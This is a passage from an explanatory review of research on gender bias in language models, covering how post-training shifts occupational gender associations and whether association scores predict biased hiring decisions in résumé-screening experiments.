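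They then gave the base model and two post-trained versions, one with only instruction training and the other with preference training as well, 23 prompts for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the carpenter". They collected more than 3 million answers. The base model's female shares correlated strongly with those in Dolma but were usually somewhat lower. The table gives the distance from an even split between women and men, in percentage points.

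| Group of occupations | Training text | Base model | After instruction training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 37 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 32 | 37 | 1 | 18 |
| Protective services | 29 | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| Healthcare support | 1 | 2 | 25 | 37 |
| Average, all occupations | 25 | 35 | 21 | 25 |

The final version of the model, after post-training, wrote about far more women and over-represented them in most occupations. This brought construction closer to an even split and took healthcare support further from it. Averaging across occupations hides both changes, so post-training appears only to have returned the model to the level of bias in its training text. Manual jobs remained the least female throughout.

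Part of the ten-point gap between the training text and the base model may come from how the two were compared rather than from amplification. Seshadri and colleagues first found that Stable Diffusion amplified the gender imbalance in its training pictures by 12.57 points on average. When they left out captions that stated a gender and kept those most similar to their prompts, the figure fell to 4.35 points. A neutral prompt resembles a caption that doesn't state gender, and captions are more likely to state it when the worker's gender is unusual for the job. Similarly, a sentence pointing out that a carpenter is a woman adds to the count of women in Dolma but has little in common with the prompt "On a typical day, the carpenter".

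Thaler and colleagues looked for the source of the additional women in the post-training data. In the instruction data, 61% of the gender associations with occupations were male and 39% female, a more even balance than in Dolma. The preference data also leaned male, but less in the preferred answers (an imbalance of 12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). This difference could matter more than the overall lean, because preference training makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Training could therefore push the model towards women even though men outnumber them in both sets. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the data and retraining the model.

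### OLMo 3 at four stages

Gadhia and colleagues followed a newer model of the same size, OLMo 3 7B, through all its released training stages. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations, with or without a university degree, and did not specify the worker's gender. They used four versions of the model and four temperatures, and collected 20 stories for each combination of occupation, degree status, version and temperature, or 9,600 in total. A classifier then labelled each main character's gender as male, female or not stated.

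A regression separated the effect of the training stage from those of the occupation, the degree and the temperature. Each factor multiplies the odds that a character is female by a fixed number, called an *odds ratio*. The second column below gives the odds ratio for each stage compared with the base model, with its 95% confidence interval. The other columns show how each ratio would change the share of women in three invented jobs that start at 1%, 20% and 60%.

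| Version of the model | Odds ratio | Job at 1% | Job at 20% | Job at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| After instruction training | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) | 2% | 37% | 78% |
| After preference training | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) | 3% | 41% | 81% |
| After training on checkable tasks | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) | 3% | 44% | 82% |

Every figure is relative to the base model, so the odds roughly tripled over the whole of post-training. Most of the increase came in the first stage. The intervals overlap widely, so the evidence for a further rise at each later stage is weak.

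Occupation affected a character's gender far more than training stage did. Compared with an artist, the odds of a female character were 0.006 times as high for a carpenter, 0.016 times as high for a mechanic and 8.21 times as high for a secretary. The odds for a secretary were therefore more than a thousand times those for a carpenter, and a threefold increase in every occupation can't close that gap. Carpenters and mechanics remained almost always male, while in most of the other occupations the surplus of women over the official figures grew with post-training.

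The female share for each occupation at each training stage is better evidence than the regression that post-training preserves the ordering of occupations. The most male-dominated jobs stayed at the bottom. The regression cannot test whether the ordering changed because it has no term for a training stage affecting some jobs more than others, so it would give one common shift even if the jobs had changed places. Gadhia and colleagues did not calculate how closely the rankings of the four versions agree.

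Post-training changed how varied the stories were, as well as the number of women in them. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content differed across another 9,600 stories, whose prompts stated the character's gender. The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. By the final stage, the stories about men were more varied by about half a standard deviation. A model can therefore write about more women while its stories about them become less varied relative to its stories about men.

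### An unexplained increase

Gender counts from the instruction data, the obvious place to look for the source of the additional women, do not explain why the odds of a character being a woman more than doubled. Gadhia and colleagues counted 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones in the data, a female surplus of 7.7%. If the model had copied this balance, 52% of its characters would be women. When one of the 15 occupations appeared in the data, the worker was usually a man.

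However, the audit may have missed the relevant part of the data. It classified the gender of workers in the user's side of each exchange, but instruction training usually teaches a model to produce the assistant's side. The stories the assistant wrote in reply could lean female even if users' questions lean male. A word count over the whole collection might not reveal this either, because stories about invented workers may be a small part of it.

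The prompts are another possible cause, because the base model needed different wording from the later versions. All three comparisons in the table are with the base model, so they all combine the effect of training with the effect of the new wording. Thaler and colleagues also had to change their prompts between the base model and the post-trained versions. The two OLMo results are in the same direction, but both have this weakness.

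Prompt wording could also help explain why the two base models differ. The first OLMo wrote about too few women, whereas the base version of OLMo 3 already exceeded the official female share in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, and post-training added to that surplus. The two models were trained on different text, but the OLMo 3 prompts also asked for missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity", while the prompts for the first OLMo did not mention gender. Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender makes "he" less likely. Running the same prompts on both base models would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

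The classifier is a smaller concern. On the stories with a stated gender, it identified that gender 90.5% of the time, chose the other gender 5.5% of the time and found none 4% of the time. Some of these errors may have occurred because the story made the gender unclear, since about 16% of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. Random errors would make every occupation look closer to an even gender split. It would be worse if the classifier guessed gender from the job, because carpenters would then look more male, and nurses more female, than the model had written them.

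### Other evidence on what each stage contributes

Experiments on other kinds of bias support the idea that the first stage of training sets the pattern. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two base models on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Models that shared a base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. This is stronger causal evidence than the OLMo comparisons, because the researchers swapped the data themselves. But few of these biases involve gender, and none of the tests compares occupations with labour statistics.

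Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied the same four versions of OLMo 3 7B. They asked 4,442 open questions, such as a request for a random butterfly, and noted when a model kept giving the same answer. They then put each question in 30 everyday settings to see whether the answer persisted. Preferences that persisted in these settings affected 9.8% of questions in the base model and 12.6% after the last training stage. Those that disappeared rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of questions. They could not trace most of the preferences to any single training example, so it is not surprising that a count of gendered words did not explain the additional women.

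If gender associations behave in the same way, the ordering of occupations should change less with wording than the level does. Researchers could test this by asking each version of OLMo 3 about the same jobs in many ways. The answer would matter for attempts to fix a model with further training. When Vo and colleagues trained a model to give more varied answers, the preferences that depended on wording fell by 10.3 percentage points and the more durable ones fell by 4.5.

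The increase in women fits the contrast that Chen, Zhan and colleagues found between GPT-2 XL and newer assistants, but post-training doesn't reliably weaken stereotypes in other model families. *EuroGEST* (2025), which tests several families in multiple languages for stereotypes such as "women are weak", reports no uniform decrease after instruction training, and some of the trained models were more stereotyped than their base versions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, most stereotypes also grew stronger as the models got larger, so results from a model as small as OLMo 3 7B may not apply to the much larger assistants that employers use.

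## Whether a stereotyped association predicts a biased decision

Completing "The name of the nurse is" and scoring a nurse's application are different tasks, so a model may be biased in one but not the other.

Bayes' rule shows what separates the two tasks. Suppose an employer wants to know whether an applicant called Maria would be a good nurse or a poor one. The odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{Maria},x)}{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{Maria},x)}=\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{poor}\mid x)}\times\frac{P(\text{Maria}\mid\text{good},x)}{P(\text{Maria}\mid\text{poor},x)}$$

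Here $x$ is everything in the application except the name. The name matters only through the last fraction, which compares good nurses with poor ones. An occupation template instead measures how common women's names are among nurses of any quality. If Maria is as common a name among poor nurses as among good ones, the fraction is 1 and the name should make no difference, however strongly the model associates nursing with women.

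A language model might not follow this rule. It could treat "most nurses are women" as if it meant "women make better nurses", and the association would then affect its scores. Only experiments can show whether models do this.

The other evidence in the prompt should also matter. Suppose a model has to guess a person's job from a short text, and the name Maria is three times as common among nurses as among other people (an invented figure). If the rest of the text leaves a 50% chance that the person is a nurse, the name raises it to 75%, but it would raise a 99% chance only to 99.7%. Stereotypes should therefore have the most influence when a model has little other evidence, as in the ambiguous sentences that Kotek and colleagues used.

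### Strong associations, equal scores

Morehouse, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 for both biased associations and biased results. They found that it strongly associated occupations with gender, such as surgeons with men and nurses with women. They also had it evaluate cover letters and write new ones. It evaluated material from men and women equally, which people tend not to do, and the letters it wrote for male and female applicants were equally strong. The researchers concluded that biased associations do not necessarily lead to biased results.

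That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerns one model that is several generations out of date. A cover letter also contains a lot of evidence about the applicant, so a name should have little influence on its score. Finally, failing to find a difference does not show that any difference is small.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, dealt with this last problem by deciding in advance that an effect within 0.10 standard deviations would count as negligible. The study is about social class, not gender, and uses Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated in the wealthy neighbourhoods of Santiago. It measured association by showing each of eight models a surname and asking it to divide 100 points among types of school or university, from low to high status. It measured decisions by having each model score 192 invented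 profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Every profile appeared once with an elite surname, once with a common surname and once without a name.

| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect of an elite surname on the decision score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
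| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

For five models, the effect on decisions was negligible by the criterion set in advance. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to tell, and Llama 4 Maverick was close to the limit, although its association was among the weakest. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20, but eight models are too few to estimate it precisely. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about −0.59 to 0.79. The individual results for Gemini and Claude are more informative because both models showed a very strong association but almost no effect on decisions.

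However, the design made equal treatment fairly easy, because each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence and the main prompts specified how much weight to give each. Gemini ranked the profiles almost exactly as those weights required, so surnames could have little effect. Abdullah X also ran a version without the weights, and no difference between elite and common surnames was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. That partly answers the objection, but real applications are messier than these profiles.

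Qwen 3.7 Max also gave profiles lower scores when they included a surname, which the association test could not have predicted. Compared with the same profiles without a surname, scores were 2.7 points lower for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones.

### Choosing between two people

The main opposing evidence comes from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In its association test, a model assigns one of two group labels to each word in a list. For example, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to arts, literature and music, and "boy" to physics, engineering and maths.

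The decision tests used the same stereotypes as the association tests. In one, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, yet it overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people. Across all eight models, decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than associations were.

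Bai and colleagues made the models choose between two people because psychologists have found that such comparisons reveal bias better than separate ratings do. In hiring, even a very small average effect on scores can decide who gets an interview when candidates are close together. If a model scores Ben at 80.1 and Julia at 80.0, an employer with one interview slot who always takes the higher score will choose Ben.

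The workshop task, however, differs greatly from a job application. The prompt gave GPT-4 two people and two roles but no qualifications that would settle the choice, so a stereotype could easily influence it. GPT-4 had also written the profiles, and if it had made Ben sound more like a manager, its recommendation may have followed partly from its own text. The experiment does show that an association can affect a decision when both involve the same stereotype and there is little other evidence.

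The study doesn't show that a stronger association means a more biased decision. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, but model size seemed unrelated to bias in decisions. The models also declined to answer in 20% of the decision tests and none of the association tests, so post-training affected the two tasks differently. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also reports that bias carries over from a model to its prompted use, but it relies on correlations and makes no claim about causes.

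Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, which may also change the result. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares scores on the same association test with reasoning switched on and off, and reports that reasoning reduced measured bias in some cases but not all. A template score obtained without reasoning may therefore not even describe the associations of a screening tool that reasons first.

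### Looking inside the model

Developers could look for bias in a model's internal numbers if it appeared there before reaching the output. An and colleagues tested this with the direction they had found in those numbers for separating female from male. The correlation between a first name's position along that direction and the share of people with the name who are female was 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Mistral-7B. In three of the four models, an occupation in the same sentence shifted ambiguous names more than strongly gendered ones.

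An and colleagues then compared these positions with the models' output in their name-swapping test. The test used 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, with gendered pronouns removed, and about 3.55 million prompts per model. One biography described a writer of daily devotions for sports fans. Llama classified the person as a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, but as a journalist when it was Alejandra or Khadijah.

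For each occupation, they calculated two coefficients. The *bias coefficient* is the correlation between how female a name is and how often the model recognised the occupation correctly. The *internal coefficient* is the correlation between the name's position inside the model and the probability the model gave to the correct occupation. If the internal coefficient reliably detected biased output, the two would agree. Some results for Llama are below.

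| Occupation | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Journalist | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Surgeon | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Across all 28 occupations, the two coefficients had a correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral, so the internal coefficient partly predicts biased output, but it is unreliable for any particular job. For nurses it largely misses a strong bias in the output, for professors it suggests a bias that is barely present, and for surgeons it has the wrong sign. The overall correlation is therefore little help to an employer hiring for a specific job.

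Guessing someone's occupation is also different from selecting them. A wrong guess matters most in a tool that sorts online profiles by occupation to find people to invite, because a dietitian whom the model misclassifies as a personal trainer would never appear in a search for dietitians.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for something closer to an employer's interests, namely how a model represents a person's expertise. They wrote one set of sentences in which the speaker claims long experience and another in which the speaker is a beginner. Subtracting the model's average internal numbers for the beginners from those for the experts gave an expertise direction $e$, and from this they calculated an expertise score for any text:

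$$E=h\cdot\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

where $h$ is the list of internal numbers at the end of the text. A higher $E$ means that the model's internal state is further towards the expert end.

They then checked whether this direction affects hiring decisions. Three small open models read 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that signalled gender and race, and answered yes or no to hiring each candidate. The researchers added or subtracted a multiple of $e$ as the model ran, a technique called *steering*.

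| Model | Hired, steered towards beginner | Hired, no steering | Hired, steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction therefore has a causal effect on decisions. Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but Fuentes and Mueller report that the internal signals did. They argue that behavioural tests can underestimate bias, and that unusual prompts or further training might cause a hidden internal difference to affect decisions.

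The experiment doesn't establish that this would happen, though the concern is reasonable. Steering shows that a large enough push changes the answer, but the internal differences between groups may be much smaller than that push. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the model's ordinary decisions seem to depend mainly on something other than those scores. The evidence on gender is also inconsistent. In the paper's other experiment, where users asked the models professional questions, the text describes hidden effects of gender and race, but the caption to the main comparison reports no significant differences for either.

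Yes-or-no answers could also hide a small bias. If a candidate's internal score is well above the model's threshold for a yes, a name that slightly lowers the score won't change the answer, but it could change the candidate's place in a ranking.

### Using bias scores to choose a model

An employer might compare several models on a template test and buy the one with the lowest score. That only makes sense if models with weaker associations also make less biased decisions.

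Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested the same assumption for word vectors in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They increased or reduced the bias in word vectors, built applications with them, and measured the bias in both the vectors and the applications across hundreds of trained models. They measured associations in the vectors with a version of the score Caliskan and colleagues had used. The applications either worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech.

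No relationship between association scores and application bias held across all the conditions. In the pronoun task, the two had a moderate positive correlation for one type of word vector and none for the other. For English hate speech there was no overall relationship, and for Spanish hate speech against women the only correlation was negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the pronoun task to give the clearest result, because both that task and the association test use common career words.

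Later work supports that explanation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association tests built from the applications' own words. The correlation became moderate to high for the pronoun task but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation from earlier research disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the association score came from a different dataset than the application score. An association test can therefore predict bias in an application, but mainly when the two share the same content. A template and a résumé-scoring task usually share only the job title.

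Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan point out in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (2025) that psychologists have seen something similar in people. They cite research in which implicit attitudes towards Afrocentric hair texture were a stronger predictor than general anti-Black attitudes, and they recommend choosing a bias test to suit the behaviour being predicted.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of templates against realistic use. The short test gave a model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. The three longer tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of an imaginary product user with that job, and a simple text about such a worker for people learning English. All the tests used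 the same 40 occupations, and for each test the researchers calculated the distance from an even split, the overall lean towards men and the agreement with stereotypes. The table shows the rank correlations between the short test and each longer task across seven models.

| Longer task | Distance from an even split | Lean towards men | Agreement with stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
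| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Texts for language learners | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12. In all nine comparisons, the least biased of the seven models on the short test was not the least biased on the longer task. Choosing a model at random would also fail all nine times with a probability of about 25%, so this is only weak evidence against the short test.

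Seven models are too few to rule out a useful relationship. With seven, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and these seven were different sizes of only two model families, Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM. The short test also uses a poor template. Few sentences continue "accountant is" with "he" or "her", so the score depends on words the model would rarely write there. However, Lum and colleagues tried ten versions of the short test on the Llama-2 models, and the correlations stayed low.

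Bias scores on the three longer tasks hardly predicted each other either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, and this result is probably more important for employers than the other one. All three tasks involve writing about an imaginary worker, so they resemble each other far more than they resemble scoring applications. If a model's bias score for bedtime stories is a poor predictor of its bias in user profiles, there is little reason to expect the score to predict bias in a shortlist.

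### What a template score can support

A strong template score is a good reason to test a hiring system, because it shows that the model links the job with one gender, which could affect how it treats applicants. But no known method converts the score into the size of an effect on hiring. A model that makes 97% of its nurses women could give Maria a large advantage over David, a tiny one, or none.

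The score doesn't reliably indicate the direction of a hiring bias either. Fuentes and Mueller note that training meant to remove bias sometimes causes a bias against the stereotype. So a model could favour Maria for a carpentry job because she is a woman, even if nearly all the carpenters in its answers are men. Correcting its decisions on the basis of the template score would then make the bias worse by favouring women further.

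A low template score is no reason to skip testing the employer's own system. Even with matched words, the 2024 analysis of word vectors found an accuracy gap of around 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the association score was zero. A useful test would give the system the same applications under women's and men's names, with the prompt and settings it will use in practice. It should also include candidates close to the cut-off, where a small difference in scores can change who gets an interview.

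## What happens when models judge job applicants

The direct way to find out whether a model treats Maria and David differently is to give it the same application under both names. This is a *correspondence experiment*, a method economists first used on human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, for example, answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, some under names common among white Americans and others under names common among Black Americans, and counted how many employers called back. They assigned the names at random, so a gap in callback rates too large to be luck had to come from the names.

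To run the experiment on a language model, a researcher takes a résumé and a job advertisement, makes one copy of the résumé for Maria and one for David, and gives each copy to the model in a separate conversation with the same instructions. The model answers with a score, a yes or no to an interview, or a recommended salary. (In another version it sees two applicants at once and picks one.) The researcher repeats this with many résumés, names and jobs, and averages the differences:

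$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^{F}-Y_i^{M}\right)$$

Here $Y_i^{F}$ is the model's answer for résumé $i$ under a woman's name, $Y_i^{M}$ is its answer for the same résumé under a man's name, and $n$ is the number of résumés. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, $\Delta$ is the gap between women's and men's interview rates.

Models are easier to test than employers in one respect, because a model that starts each conversation afresh can judge the same résumé under two names, while a recruiter who received both copies would notice. But a model's answer about an invented applicant does not decide anything, whereas a recruiter who calls an applicant back is making a real decision about someone they believe exists.

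*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audits 13 models for gender bias, using 48,048 such pairs per model. Only pairs in which the two copies get different decisions affect the gap between women's and men's callback rates. If only the woman gets a callback in $c$ pairs and only the man does in $b$ pairs, women's rate minus men's is $(c-b)/n$, where $n$ is the total number of pairs. Suppose $c$ is 1,680 and $b$ is 1,200 (invented figures). The gap is then one percentage point in women's favour. The usual test statistic, $(c-b)/\sqrt{b+c}$, is 8.9, far above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. With this many pairs, even a gap of a quarter of a point would pass the test, so a statistically significant bias in a large audit can be very small.

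If $b$ and $c$ were both 1,440, the gap would be zero even though the decision changed in 6% of the pairs. Some of those changes could be random, since a model may answer differently when given the same résumé twice. Running identical copies of the résumés would show how many. The rest would be due to the names, with Maria favoured for some jobs and David for others.

The results also depend on how the test signals an applicant's gender. A first name may also suggest age, class or ethnicity, so a researcher who uses only a few names can't be sure that gender caused a difference in the model's judgements. Stating the applicant's gender avoids this problem but makes the purpose of the test more obvious, and Gao and Kreiss found that merely mentioning gender changes which pronouns models write.

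### Models that write the résumé and then judge it

Applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and a second model may read them. Most correspondence experiments start with a finished résumé, but Kenza Elass, Germain Gauthier, Debora Nozza and Paola Profeta, of Bocconi University in Milan, tested both the writing and the screening in *Automating inequality?*. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) records that the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026 and that Bocconi publicised it two days later.

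The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the experiment. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, 60 for each combination of model and occupation. The researchers varied the applicant's gender at random and kept the other conditions the same. The plan preregistered in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) had three versions of the prompt, in which the job seeker was identified as a woman, identified as a man, or given no gender.

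The models' résumés for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The Bocconi researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a separate program to guess from the remaining words whether each résumé was for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

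Deleting the name from a model-written résumé therefore doesn't hide the applicant's gender from software that looks for it. But the 81% figure measures how recognisable the differences are, not how much they matter to an employer. A program can reach high accuracy by combining many small clues, none of which would affect a hiring decision. The figure also applies only to text these models wrote for applicants whose gender they knew, not to résumés that people write themselves.

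In the second stage, the models scored the applicants. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Across all 98 occupations, the average gap was close to zero.

A lower score could come from the words in the résumé or from the gender stated with it, and the design separated the two. Let $S(r,l)$ be the average score of a résumé written for a person of gender $r$ and presented as belonging to a person of gender $l$, with $w$ for a woman and $m$ for a man. The whole gap splits into two parts:

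$$S(w,w)-S(m,m)=\underbrace{S(w,w)-S(w,m)}_{\text{label}}+\underbrace{S(w,m)-S(m,m)}_{\text{wording}}$$

Suppose résumés written for women score 78.0 when labelled as a woman's and 79.0 when labelled as a man's, while résumés written for men score 80.2. These invented figures give a gap of 2.2 points, or 2.7%, with 1.0 point due to the label and 1.2 to the wording. Both effects appear in the real data. The models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed the stated gender, and the wording chosen in the first stage also affected the result. A woman applying for a male-dominated job could therefore be put at a slight disadvantage at both stages, when one model writes her résumé and when another scores it.

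### From a small gap in scores to a gap in interviews

Even a difference of 2.7% can matter, because an employer usually interviews only the applicants above some cut-off. In the researchers' hiring simulation, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen in occupations where women are less than 10% of workers.

The effect of a given score gap depends on how selective the employer is. The table assumes that men average 80 points and women 2.7% less, that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight points, and that everyone above a fixed cut-off gets an interview. These assumptions are invented, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't reconstruct the simulation.

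| Men who get an interview | Women who get an interview | Gap (points) | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39.4% | 10.6 | 79% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 6.7 | 67% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 4.0 | 60% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 2.2 | 56% |

As the employer gets stricter, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the relative disadvantage grows. With a gap of 4.8 points, women would be about 10% less likely than men to get an interview if half of the men got one, and almost 50% less likely if a tenth of the men did. Judging how serious the gap is therefore requires the underlying pass rates. American enforcement agencies look at the ratio between women's and men's pass rates.

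The table also assumes that the scores are fairly spread out. If most applicants score within a point or two of the cut-off, as they may when a model gives nearly everyone a score in the eighties, the same 2.7% would determine the outcome for far more of them.

These results are for groups of occupations. Each occupation had 360 résumés across the six models. If half were for women and each counted once, the margin of error on a difference in pass rates could be as large as ten points either way, too wide to establish a 4.8-point gap for carpenters alone. The experiments also used only English prompts, covered only the US labour market and didn't track actual hiring, so they can't show how many women have lost interviews.

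### Asking the model to be fair

The Bocconi researchers asked the models to be gender-neutral, an instruction employers could easily add to a prompt, but this changed almost nothing. When they told the models to favour women, the models overcorrected. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, puts the overcorrection at more than 20% of the score in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a set of expert reactions to the study. That is more than seven times the gap it would have to correct. The models overcorrected regardless of occupation, raising women's scores even in jobs like nursing, where women already had an advantage.

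One plausible explanation is that neither instruction contains the information needed to correct the bias, which is the size and direction of the error in the model's score for a given applicant and occupation. "Be neutral" specifies neither, and "favour women" specifies only a direction, which is wrong for about half the occupations. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Carrasco Farré adds that, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias.

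Giving the models detailed information about the applicant's education and experience reduced the differences between the résumés they wrote for women and men. A model has less to invent when it has a real work history to summarise. But the bias in scoring remained.

### How opposite gaps cancel out

An overall gap is a weighted average of the gaps in separate occupations:

$$\Delta=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

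Here $\Delta_k$ is the gap for occupation group $k$ and $w_k$ is that group's share of the test. The next table uses the gaps from the PNAS experiment for the most male and the most female occupations and assumes no gap for the occupations in between. It compares three invented mixes of occupations and keeps everything else the same.

| Occupations in the test | Under 10% women (gap −2.7%) | In between (gap 0) | Over 80% women (gap +2.7%) | Average gap |
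|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Mostly manual trades | 60% | 30% | 10% | −1.4% |
| Mostly care and office work | 10% | 30% | 60% | +1.4% |

Three teams could test the same model correctly, and one could find it fair, another biased against women and the third biased against men.

Carrasco Farré makes the stronger claim that an AI system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That is possible in principle, but it overstates these results. If the gap runs from −2.7% in the most male-dominated jobs to +2.7% in the most female-dominated ones, it probably passes through zero somewhere in between, and it may be very small for fairly mixed occupations such as bartending.

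The average also doesn't show which applicants are disadvantaged. If 100 people apply for nursing jobs, 87 of them women, and 100 apply for carpentry jobs, 3 of them women, a model that favours women in nursing and men in carpentry helps 184 of the 200 applicants relative to the other gender. It disadvantages the 13 men applying to be nurses and the 3 women applying to be carpenters, who are the applicants whose hiring would reduce occupational segregation. This kind of bias can therefore keep occupations segregated even if the model has no general preference for men or women.

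Pooling can also hide disparities in real hiring data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had assessed for 156 employers. They found racial disparities when they analysed each position separately, but not when they pooled all the data.

The PNAS result ties decisions to labour statistics more closely than any template study does, because an occupation's official female share indicates which gender the models tend to disfavour. But the researchers compared the scores with workforce data, not with the models' own associations between gender and occupation. The pattern could come from the models associating carpenters with men, or from what they have learned about how people write and evaluate carpenters' résumés. Measuring each model's female share for the 98 occupations as well could help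 distinguish these explanations.

### Experiments that favour women and experiments that favour men

Many earlier experiments found that models favour women overall. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models score real anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, and reported "reverse" bias, meaning bias against men. According to a review in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a paper on hiring in Japan, seven of their ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one of these industries, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were in all three.

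An, Huang, Lin and Tai got a similar result in a much larger experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs, with work experience, education, skills, gender and race varied at random. The researchers explain in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that the models favoured women but scored Black men lower than equally qualified applicants. Men's lower average therefore partly reflects the scores of Black men.

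Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women, and the pattern persisted when they changed the application material and the wording of the task. Their result on race was different, with models slightly favouring applicants who were not white.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models across 70 professions. Each model received a job description and two CVs suited to the profession, one under a man's first name and one under a woman's, and had to select the more suitable candidate. The models consistently preferred women.

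Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Who Gets the Callback?*. They took 332,044 real job advertisements from the Indian government's National Career Services portal and asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the callback. eWeek reports that they ran more than 40 million simulations, or about 120 for each advertisement. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. When the researchers sorted the advertisements into standard occupational categories, they found that women's callback rates were lower in male-dominated occupations than in female-dominated ones.

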